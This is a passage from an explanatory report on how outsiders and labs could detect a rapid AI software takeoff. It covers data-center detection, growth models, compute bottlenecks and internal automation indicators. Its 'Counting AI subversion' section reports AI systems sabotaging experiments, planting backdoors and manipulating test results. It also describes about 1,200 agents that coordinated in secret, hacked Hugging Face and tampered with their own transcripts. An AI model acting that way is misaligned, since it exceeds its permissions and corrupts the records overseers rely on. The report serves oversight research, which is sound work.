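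A perfect score for large sites can mislead too, if the sample is small. A program that misses one site in ten would still have about a 4% chance of finding all 30 sites in a test of 30. The test also has to use known data centers, which are probably easier to recognize than the ones nobody has found.

Searching a whole country is harder than sorting a set of images. Suppose a country has a million large buildings and the program wrongly flags 1% of them. Analysts would have to check 10,000 false alarms, perhaps to find a handful of real sites. This may explain why Epoch AI warns about sites under 100 MW even though Clymer's program could recognize sites a tenth that size. Epoch AI usually needs a reason to look at a place before it can study the cooling equipment there.

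### Hidden and scattered sites

The discussion so far has assumed that the owner isn't trying to hide anything. An owner with enough money and a strong motive could weaken any of these signs, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They still think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal, because it would need a lot of power, equipment and staff, and the people who build and run it could talk. But they say researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment, so their range is more of an informed guess than a measurement.

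Cooperating governments could find much more computing capacity than the public can. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the US and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips if they agreed to use suppliers' customer records to find them. The missing 1.5% would have been about 300,000 H100e in March 2026, enough for three sites of 100,000 each. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about them.

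A developer might also spread its work over several sites. Training a large model used to require one very large data center, because the chips constantly exchange data and long-distance links were too slow. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described a Google DeepMind method that cut the bandwidth needed to train across distant data centers by a factor of about 100. If such methods work at the largest scale, a training run could use more chips than any single data center holds. Ten sites of 10,000 H100e could do some of the work of one site with 100,000, and each would be close to the limit of what satellites can identify.

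But scattering also gives outsiders more sites to find. If they had a 50% chance of finding each of the ten sites, and the chances were independent, all ten would go undetected only about once in a thousand attempts. If the chance were 5% per site, that would happen about 60% of the time. So scattering helps to avoid notice only if the smaller sites are much harder to find than one large site. The sites might also share suppliers or staff, so finding one could lead investigators to the others. But outsiders who found one small site might not realize that it was part of something bigger.

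Software research may not need a single large site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A developer can run separate experiments in different places without any new training method. So total compute is probably a better measure of what a developer could do in the software loop than the size of its largest building.

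### What might intelligence services know?

Unlike the public, intelligence services can recruit people inside a project, intercept communications and place sensors near a suspected site. The sensors can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions and the vibrations of cooling machinery, and vibrations can reveal even underground activity. Because someone has to suspect a site before sensors can be placed there, Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

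Intercepted internet traffic probably adds little, because during training most of the data moves between chips inside the facility and never reaches an outside network. The traffic that does leave is small and irregular, so it is at best a weak sign. Human sources may be more valuable, because every large site employs people who know what it is for. Smaller sites, however, have fewer employees and leave fewer records.

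None of this shows how small a site intelligence services can find. They combine sources that outsiders never see, and they have good reasons to keep their successes and failures secret. A government that says nothing about hidden data centers in another country may have found none, or it may be protecting an informant.

Specialists outside government are also guessing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to estimate China's compute from public sources and expresses hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate of its own. It also argues that the government can't know how China is using the compute unless cloud providers identify their customers. Requiring them to do so would help identify foreign customers of American cloud companies, but it wouldn't reveal a state project on Chinese soil.

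### Who is using the chips, and for what?

Outsiders can locate and measure a site without knowing who owns it or who uses it. Developers often plan new sites through companies with uninformative names. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which belongs to Meta. The owner's name usually becomes public eventually, but the owner may not be the user. For example, Google owns the chips at its Omaha site, and Epoch AI lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

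OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. One data center can also serve several customers at once. The estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* for the end of 2025 show how much uncertainty this creates.

| Developer | Compute in use (median) | 90% confidence interval |
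|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55–0.70 million |

The range is narrowest for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which owned most of the compute it used. For Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, the upper end is more than two and a half times the lower end, because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips. Google also uses its chips for search and advertising and rents them to other companies. Epoch AI can't say whether cloud customers, internal labs or the companies' own products get the largest share of the compute at the big cloud companies.

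Of these developers, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its compute over time in terms of power. The figure rose from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold over those two years, faster than its power, because the chips also improved. These disclosures are better evidence than outsiders could get from images alone, but OpenAI could stop publishing them.

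Outsiders still can't tell from a developer's total compute how much of it goes to research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development, which includes training new models, and about half to run models for customers. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development. Satellites can't detect such a shift because the same chips can do both kinds of work. Once a data center is running, ordinary images show little activity apart from vehicles. Thermal images from drones can help show that the machines are on, but not what they are computing.

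If OpenAI had moved a tenth of its compute from customers to research at the end of 2025, its researchers would have gained about 174,000 H100e without any construction. That is more than twice the estimated capacity of Horinger.

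## Could AI software improve itself rapidly without new construction?

Moving chips from customers to research could start a takeoff if each software improvement helps AI researchers find the next one sooner. Progress could then keep accelerating on the same machines. But if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, progress would jump and then slow down.

### The growth equation

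Economists often describe research with an equation that links the speed of progress to the amount of research labor and to how much researchers have already discovered. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software, for example how little compute it needs to reach a given result, and dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- E is effective research labor, the total research work that people and AI systems do.
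- λ (lambda) shows how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as much labor makes progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect less than that, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation it grows with the software itself, because chips can run twice as many AI researchers if each one needs half as much computing. Chan and colleagues therefore set E equal to A times a constant. The growth rate of software quality then becomes:

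(dA/dt) ÷ A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2. When software quality doubles, twice as many AI researchers do twice the work, while ideas become about 1.4 times harder to find. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of about 1.4. If β were 2 instead, r would be 0.5. Ideas would become four times harder to find with each doubling, and the growth rate would halve.

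### Estimates of r

The main estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with existing estimates of how fast the software in each of these subfields had become more efficient.

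For language models, the 90% credible interval is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values both above and below 1, so the loop could fade in those subfields.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data are poor. Counting papers on language models leaves out useful work from other fields. For example, many language models use "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision. For software quality, they had only an average growth rate, not a value for each year, so they had to assume steady progress.

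Their second method uses OpenAI's growth after November 2022. Each year, its compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times more efficient to train. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. That is slightly faster than the software improved, which implies an r of about 0.96.

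The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that the data come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and that some software improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), mainly help at large scale. On fixed hardware, r would then be lower than the historical estimates. But most estimates ignore improvements that engineers make after a model's initial training, which could make r higher. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed earlier estimates from ordinary software research and similarly concluded that accelerating growth is plausible but the evidence isn't conclusive.

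### A tenfold faster pace within 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to work out how fast progress could accelerate after full automation:

1. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long.
3. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
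4. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from there, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The 17 months are counted from full automation rather than from today. The calculation assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows the research.

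Most of the acceleration comes late. The first three doublings take more than ten months, and by then the pace has only slightly more than doubled. The ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. If the pattern continued, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, so the equation must stop holding at some point. As Ho and Whitfill note, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

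The 17-month figure also depends on parameters that nobody can estimate well. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, and Ho and Whitfill consider values above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β, r, is still about right. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so halving both would leave r unchanged but increase the time to reach the tenfold pace to about 32 months.

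Physical limits probably wouldn't slow progress this early. Nine doublings improve the software about 500-fold, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software can improve at least a millionfold after AI research is automated.

The AI workforce would also start out very large. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's existing capacity could match roughly 20 million researchers. At full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would increase such a workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the US took seven decades to grow that much.

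However, the starting figure counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running its models. If the company used all of it for research, its customers would lose access and notice immediately. They might not notice if it used 1%, which would still provide far more AI researchers than the number of human researchers it employs.

### Do experiments need more compute?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use compute. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 100 large experiments a month. If it adds a million AI researchers, it can still run only 100. The AI researchers could choose the experiments more carefully, or try out ideas on much smaller models, but it is unclear how much that would help.

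Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress however much labor there is. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with trucks and drivers.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The labs bought so much more of it that pay became a smaller share of their research costs, as expected if compute and labor can replace each other. This gave a σ of 2.58.

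Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As the leading models grow, experiments may have to grow too to show what works at that size. So they counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a lab could run, instead of counting raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to pay, yet the labs spent a growing share of their money on them. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that AI labor can't replace large experiments at all.

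The table shows why this matters on fixed hardware.

| σ | Role of compute | Condition for a software explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Labor can make up for missing compute | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Compute slows progress but sets no ceiling | r × labor's share of research costs above 1 |
| Below 1 | Compute sets a ceiling on research effort | Ideas get easier to find over time (β below 0) |

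Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion. Even in the middle case, rapid self-improvement is hard to sustain. If labor accounts for a third of research costs, Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the loop fades.

Better software reduces the compute that a given experiment needs, but it also makes the leading models more powerful by the same factor. If experiments have to keep up with those models, the two effects cancel out, and a cluster that could run ten near-frontier experiments last year can still run only ten this year.

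The way to overcome this bottleneck is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers could predict the behavior of a leading model from tests a thousandth of its size, they could run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu show that such a one-time gain doesn't change the conditions in the table. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at these predictions. Chan and colleagues think this is possible, since people can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

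The data can't settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab and every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate, −0.10, could be badly wrong for this reason, so it is fairly weak evidence for a bottleneck.

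A compute bottleneck also wouldn't rule out a large speedup. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a standard formula in which σ is about 0.83, low enough for compute to limit how fast software can progress. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster at first, though the pace would fall as ideas got harder to find. With a σ of zero, there would be no speedup. A σ below 1 is therefore compatible with anything from no speedup to a brief but dangerous one.

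### Tasks that AI can't do yet

AI may improve at most research tasks while remaining poor at a few, so the assumption of full automation is convenient but may be wrong. A million AI systems that can do 90% of the work would have to wait for people to do the rest.

The standard equation also treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the absurd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

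Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit the overall pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each gets less compute. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion.

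This replaces r with two numbers, which must both be above 1. Tadepalli's capability data came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and measures how long a task they can complete. The efficiency data came from earlier studies.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. In this model AI never takes over the last research task, but an explosion can still occur if the share of tasks left to people shrinks quickly enough. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, compared with 85% in the fifth where it improved fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast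 efficiency improves.

The model also leaves out the compute a lab needs for experiments and training. If compute for either is a serious bottleneck, 49% is too high.

Uneven abilities could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by nearly half and then stops falling, because AI hasn't improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of models. During a spurt, progress would look like the start of an explosion even to people inside the lab.

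### Training runs and the length of the loop

Improvements that require a new leading model have to wait for its three-month training run. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one cycle of self-improvement the generation time. The usual equations omit this delay because they treat progress as continuous. Once Ord includes it, progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however much each generation improves. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord considers this the more likely outcome.

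The delay is a problem for Chan and colleagues' calculation, in which the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. Either a three-month training run would have to produce several doublings at once, or most of the gains would have to come from quicker methods, such as fine-tuning an existing model or giving it better tools. Ord expects these quicker methods to stop producing gains soon if the underlying model stays the same. Better algorithms could also shorten training, but probably not indefinitely.

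Ord thinks an explosion might have several phases if the generation time reached a minimum. Progress would first accelerate as AI replaced people and the loop got shorter. It would then settle into steady exponential growth, much faster than today's, and finally level off near some limit. In the middle phase, if every generation took three months and doubled the quality of the software, the gain would be 16-fold a year, compared with about threefold recently. Ord also points out that making today's research ten times faster would produce a decade of progress each year, without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

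Ord's work implies that an explosion would be hard to identify early, because whether growth continues depends on the whole future course of the loop, including how far the generation time can fall. A few months of measurements would provide evidence, but even someone with full access to the lab couldn't use them to confirm or rule out an explosion.

### How close are today's systems?

An explosion would need AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether that is already happening. They multiply three numbers:

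- the returns to research effort, r, which they set at 1
- how much research productivity rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much AI capability rises when algorithms become more efficient, which they put at 6.5

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With these values, the acceleration sustains itself only if a one-point rise in the index increases research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

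The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

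The result offers only limited reassurance, because the uncertainty about r alone is large enough to change it. If r were 1.9, at the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, below the estimated 9% gain. The true gain is probably below 9%, though, and compute bottlenecks could reduce it further.

### Would AI need practice in the outside world?

Some people think a software explosion inside a data center wouldn't produce an AI that is better than people at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good at what it can practice, and that a data center offers practice in only a few things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. An isolated AI could keep raising its test scores without getting better at the real tasks.

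Programmers have left a huge amount of code on the internet, and that code is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took. A model can read many articles about negotiation without seeing a complete negotiation. Learning more from each example wouldn't help a model learn a job if there were no examples of it.

Reed doesn't think simulations could fill the gap. AI researchers couldn't tell whether a simulated task was realistic if they had never encountered the real one. Some information, such as what customers will choose when they see a new product, doesn't exist until people act. Tests can mislead in programming too. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming test.

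One objection is that a sufficiently good learner could leave the data center and learn everything else on the job. Reed answers that a lab would need a wide range of real problems to find out whether it had built such a learner.

If Reed is right, AI systems would have to work in thousands of workplaces on the way to general superintelligence, and people there would notice. Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to internal deployment, which seems to go too far. Reed admits that part of the argument is a guess, and the argument applies least to AI research, the one skill that the software loop needs. An AI company can give its systems endless practice at AI research, because they can change some code, run it and measure the result.

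Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so it could accelerate for some time while the economy hardly changed. Narrow abilities can be dangerous too. Chan and colleagues mention cyber as an area where AI could become superhuman long before it does so in general, and a lab can let its systems practice hacking on its own computers. Outsiders might therefore notice an AI learning to run a large company, which would take practice outside the lab, but not one learning to break into the company's network.

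AI systems also don't have to practice in public. Reed notes that labs could recreate parts of the economy themselves, though this would take time and a lot of money. Labs already have products with huge numbers of users, so collecting more customer data would look like ordinary business.

### What the bottlenecks would reveal

The more the software loop depends on things outside the lab, the more of it outsiders can see.

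| What the loop needs | What the company would do | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| More AI researchers | Move chips from customers to research | Tighter usage limits or slower service |
| More compute for experiments | Buy or rent chips | Chip orders, leases and construction |
| New training runs | Use a large cluster for months | Very little, if the cluster already exists |
| People for hard-to-automate tasks | Hire and keep researchers | Job advertisements, and employees who might talk |
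| Practice in real workplaces | Release products or work with other firms | Customers, contracts and partner firms |

A company can gain only so much research compute by reassigning its chips. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, so cutting off every customer would only have roughly doubled that amount. If σ is close to zero, any further acceleration would require more hardware, and outsiders who track a company's compute could put a rough ceiling on its progress. If σ is well above 1, tracking compute would help them very little, because better software could keep expanding the workforce on the same chips.

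Even a software loop that needs more hardware might not stand out. The world's AI compute is already growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company whose loop needed three times as much compute each year would look like other growing AI companies, so outsiders could see that it had the hardware for a takeoff but not whether one had begun.

Outsiders would also miss changes in how a lab divides its research compute. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders know about this shift only because the company announced it.

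## What measurements inside a lab would show software progress speeding up?

OpenAI's 100-fold figure came from its own records, and a lab's internal records are where the start of a software loop would show up first. A lab knows how it divides its chips, what its staff work on and how well its unreleased models perform. But these records can be hard to interpret, because a lab can hand most of its work to AI without improving its models any faster, and it can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with automation.

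AI research automation means that AI systems take over human work in AI research and development. Acceleration means that AI starts improving faster. In a software loop, automation causes acceleration, so evidence of only one isn't enough to show a loop.

Companies' safety policies don't agree on whether to track acceleration or automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. Anthropic's threshold is based on acceleration and is met when AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold is closer to automation. It covers models that help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A company that produces code easily but runs experiments slowly could cross OpenAI's threshold while remaining far from Anthropic's.

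### Measuring how much work AI does

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators for companies to track. Only one, compute efficiency, directly measures the pace of AI progress. Most of the others concern how much work AI does or how well people supervise it.

The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to compute rather than to wages and other costs. It should rise as AI takes over work from people. Companies already have the figures in their accounts, so it is one of the easiest indicators to collect. But it can also rise for other reasons, such as larger training runs or more expensive chips. If a lab spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else, its capital share is 80%. If the price of compute then doubles and the lab buys the same amount, the share rises to 89%, even though the research is done the same way. In the data that Whitfill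 and Wu used, wages were already a shrinking share of labs' research costs between 2014 and 2024, when AI did little of the research.

A more specific indicator is how a lab divides its compute among training, experiments, customers and internal inference (running AI models for its own staff). If internal inference grows faster than customer use, the lab is probably automating more of its work, not just getting bigger. Labs track their compute closely, but to measure this split they would need a system that labels each job by purpose. Even then, internal inference could take a smaller share of compute while automation increased, because more efficient software lets the same number of AI agents run on fewer chips. Growth in the share also has to be read alongside its starting level, since a 100-fold increase could take it from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

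Labs could also measure how researchers use their time, with software that records their screens and sorts their work into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI and reviewing its output. If researchers moved from doing the work to directing and reviewing it, that would be strong evidence of automation. But the software would miss time spent thinking away from the screen, and an hour of checking AI's work may be harder than an hour of coding. Researchers might also change what they do because the company's priorities have changed. Staff may object to the surveillance.

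The table summarizes some of the other proposals.

| Indicator | How a lab would collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gains that staff report | Regular surveys, by type of task | People misjudge their gains, and may leave out work they no longer do |
| AI's part in major decisions | Questions to staff when they approve a training run or a release | Staff may play down AI's part, and the decisions may be bad |
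| Actions AI may take without approval | A list of permissions from every team | Managers may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them |
| Defects in AI's work | Checks on a random sample of code and analyses | Reviewers may be better at spotting human mistakes |
| Number of researchers | Personnel records | A lab may hire more people while AI still can't do everything |
| Performance of AI, people and mixed teams | Controlled experiments on research tasks | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |

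Controlled experiments seem the most reliable of these measurements, but they are becoming difficult to run. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by having them do some tasks without it. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study probably lost many of the people who gain most from using it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure time for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

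### Counting AI subversion

Another proposed indicator is the number and severity of incidents in which AI systems try to subvert a lab's research. For example, an AI might sabotage an experiment, put a backdoor in the company's code or manipulate test results. The lab would record what the AI was doing, how staff noticed, how much damage it did or could have done, and whether it seemed to be pursuing a goal or had just misunderstood its instructions.

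A count of such incidents is hard to interpret. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A lab could count this as one incident or as 1,200. The count could also rise because monitoring improved, or fall because AI systems learned to hide what they do.

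This indicator measures how much supervision AI needs, not how fast it is improving. It still matters for detecting a loop, because an AI that manipulates test results could distort the lab's other measurements. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest reading the indicators together. If AI takes a larger part in major decisions while its work contains more defects, the lab has reason to worry even if neither change would be alarming alone.

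### Measuring the pace of progress

Compute efficiency rises as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. If a lab can match last year's score with half as much compute, efficiency has doubled. To measure it well, the lab may have to train models it has no other use for.

Larger training runs can make software progress look faster than it is. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of 10^15 calculations, but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times that size. A lab would therefore get more out of an idea it already had just by training larger models. Efficiency also measures only how much computation a lab needs to reach a given level of performance, not how good its best model is.

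A lab could instead measure progress with benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, AI was still writing only a few percent of the code almost a year later. Progress can therefore nearly double in speed without much automation, so a lab that saw a similar jump today shouldn't assume that automated AI research caused it.

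The size of an acceleration is also hard to estimate when it has only just begun. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's estimates for its model Mythos Preview, which depend heavily on when the faster trend is assumed to start. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the trend started with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it started one model later, with Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends on only about two months of progress.

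Tests of AI research skills could give an earlier hint, since they show what AI could automate before a lab automates it. But a high score doesn't show how much AI will help in practice, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### What companies have published

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026). The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

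The figure is a share of the lines Anthropic added to its production code. It probably understates Claude's part, because Anthropic can't identify all the lines Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other automated tools, not people. Anthropic's leaders have also said Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. At Google, AI generated about 50% of new code, according to an earnings call that Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite. The difference doesn't necessarily mean Google uses AI less, because companies can define new code and AI-written code differently.

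In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which looks beyond code to how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. In it, Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

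This is closer to what the software loop requires than a share of code, because it covers more of the work and leaves out tasks that people supervise closely. But the share depends on how a company counts work. Suppose a lab has 100 tasks, and AI completes 26 of them alone. If each of those would take a person an hour and each of the others ten hours, AI has done 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the work. The share also depends on what counts as "high-level supervision". A researcher who sets a goal and reads the final result supervises much less than one who approves every experiment, but a company might describe both the same way.

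OpenAI and Google have described their use of AI in more general terms. Chan, Winter and colleagues quote statements by both companies from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026. OpenAI said that practically all parts of the company used AI assistance, including the teams that train, evaluate and secure future models. Google said that it used AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, though how much varied by task. These statements show that AI use is widespread, but not how much of the work AI does, because a researcher who asks AI one question a day counts as using it, as does one who delegates everything to it.

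OpenAI also published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September. Chan, Winter and colleagues count it and Anthropic's two reports among the voluntary efforts to track automation, but they find that companies report the key indicators unevenly and incompletely.

Some of Anthropic's other results measure what AI can do, not how much of the work it does. The company asks every new model to make the same training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean real training runs became 52 times as fast.

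In another test, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had steered a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's idea better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But when Anthropic picked 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgment is improving, but these results don't show that it is better than the researchers'.

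Companies choose which of these figures to publish. They have reason to overstate them, which can attract customers and investors, but also to understate them, which may help to avoid regulation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that independent organizations check the figures or collect them with standard methods. They also recommend that companies report sensitive data, such as compute use, to governments in confidence, perhaps only as industry-wide totals.

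### Does more code mean faster progress?

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would have done before. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of research, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

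People also have to review the code, and Anthropic says that this review has become a bottleneck. The parts of a process that haven't become faster limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code as before. In July 2026, METR published a note by Thomas Kwa on what that might mean for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every line of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as designing an experiment. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their code output, because the other work would fill the whole day. So either the other work limits output less strictly than this example assumes, or much of the new code is less valuable than the old.

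Kwa prefers the first explanation. Under a standard economic formula in which coding and other work can partly replace each other, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is closer to the second explanation. Its guess was that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

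Staff surveys don't settle whether software progress is speeding up. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In its own survey, METR asks about speed and value separately, because people who work faster may spend the extra time on less important tasks. But it finds that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR also reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

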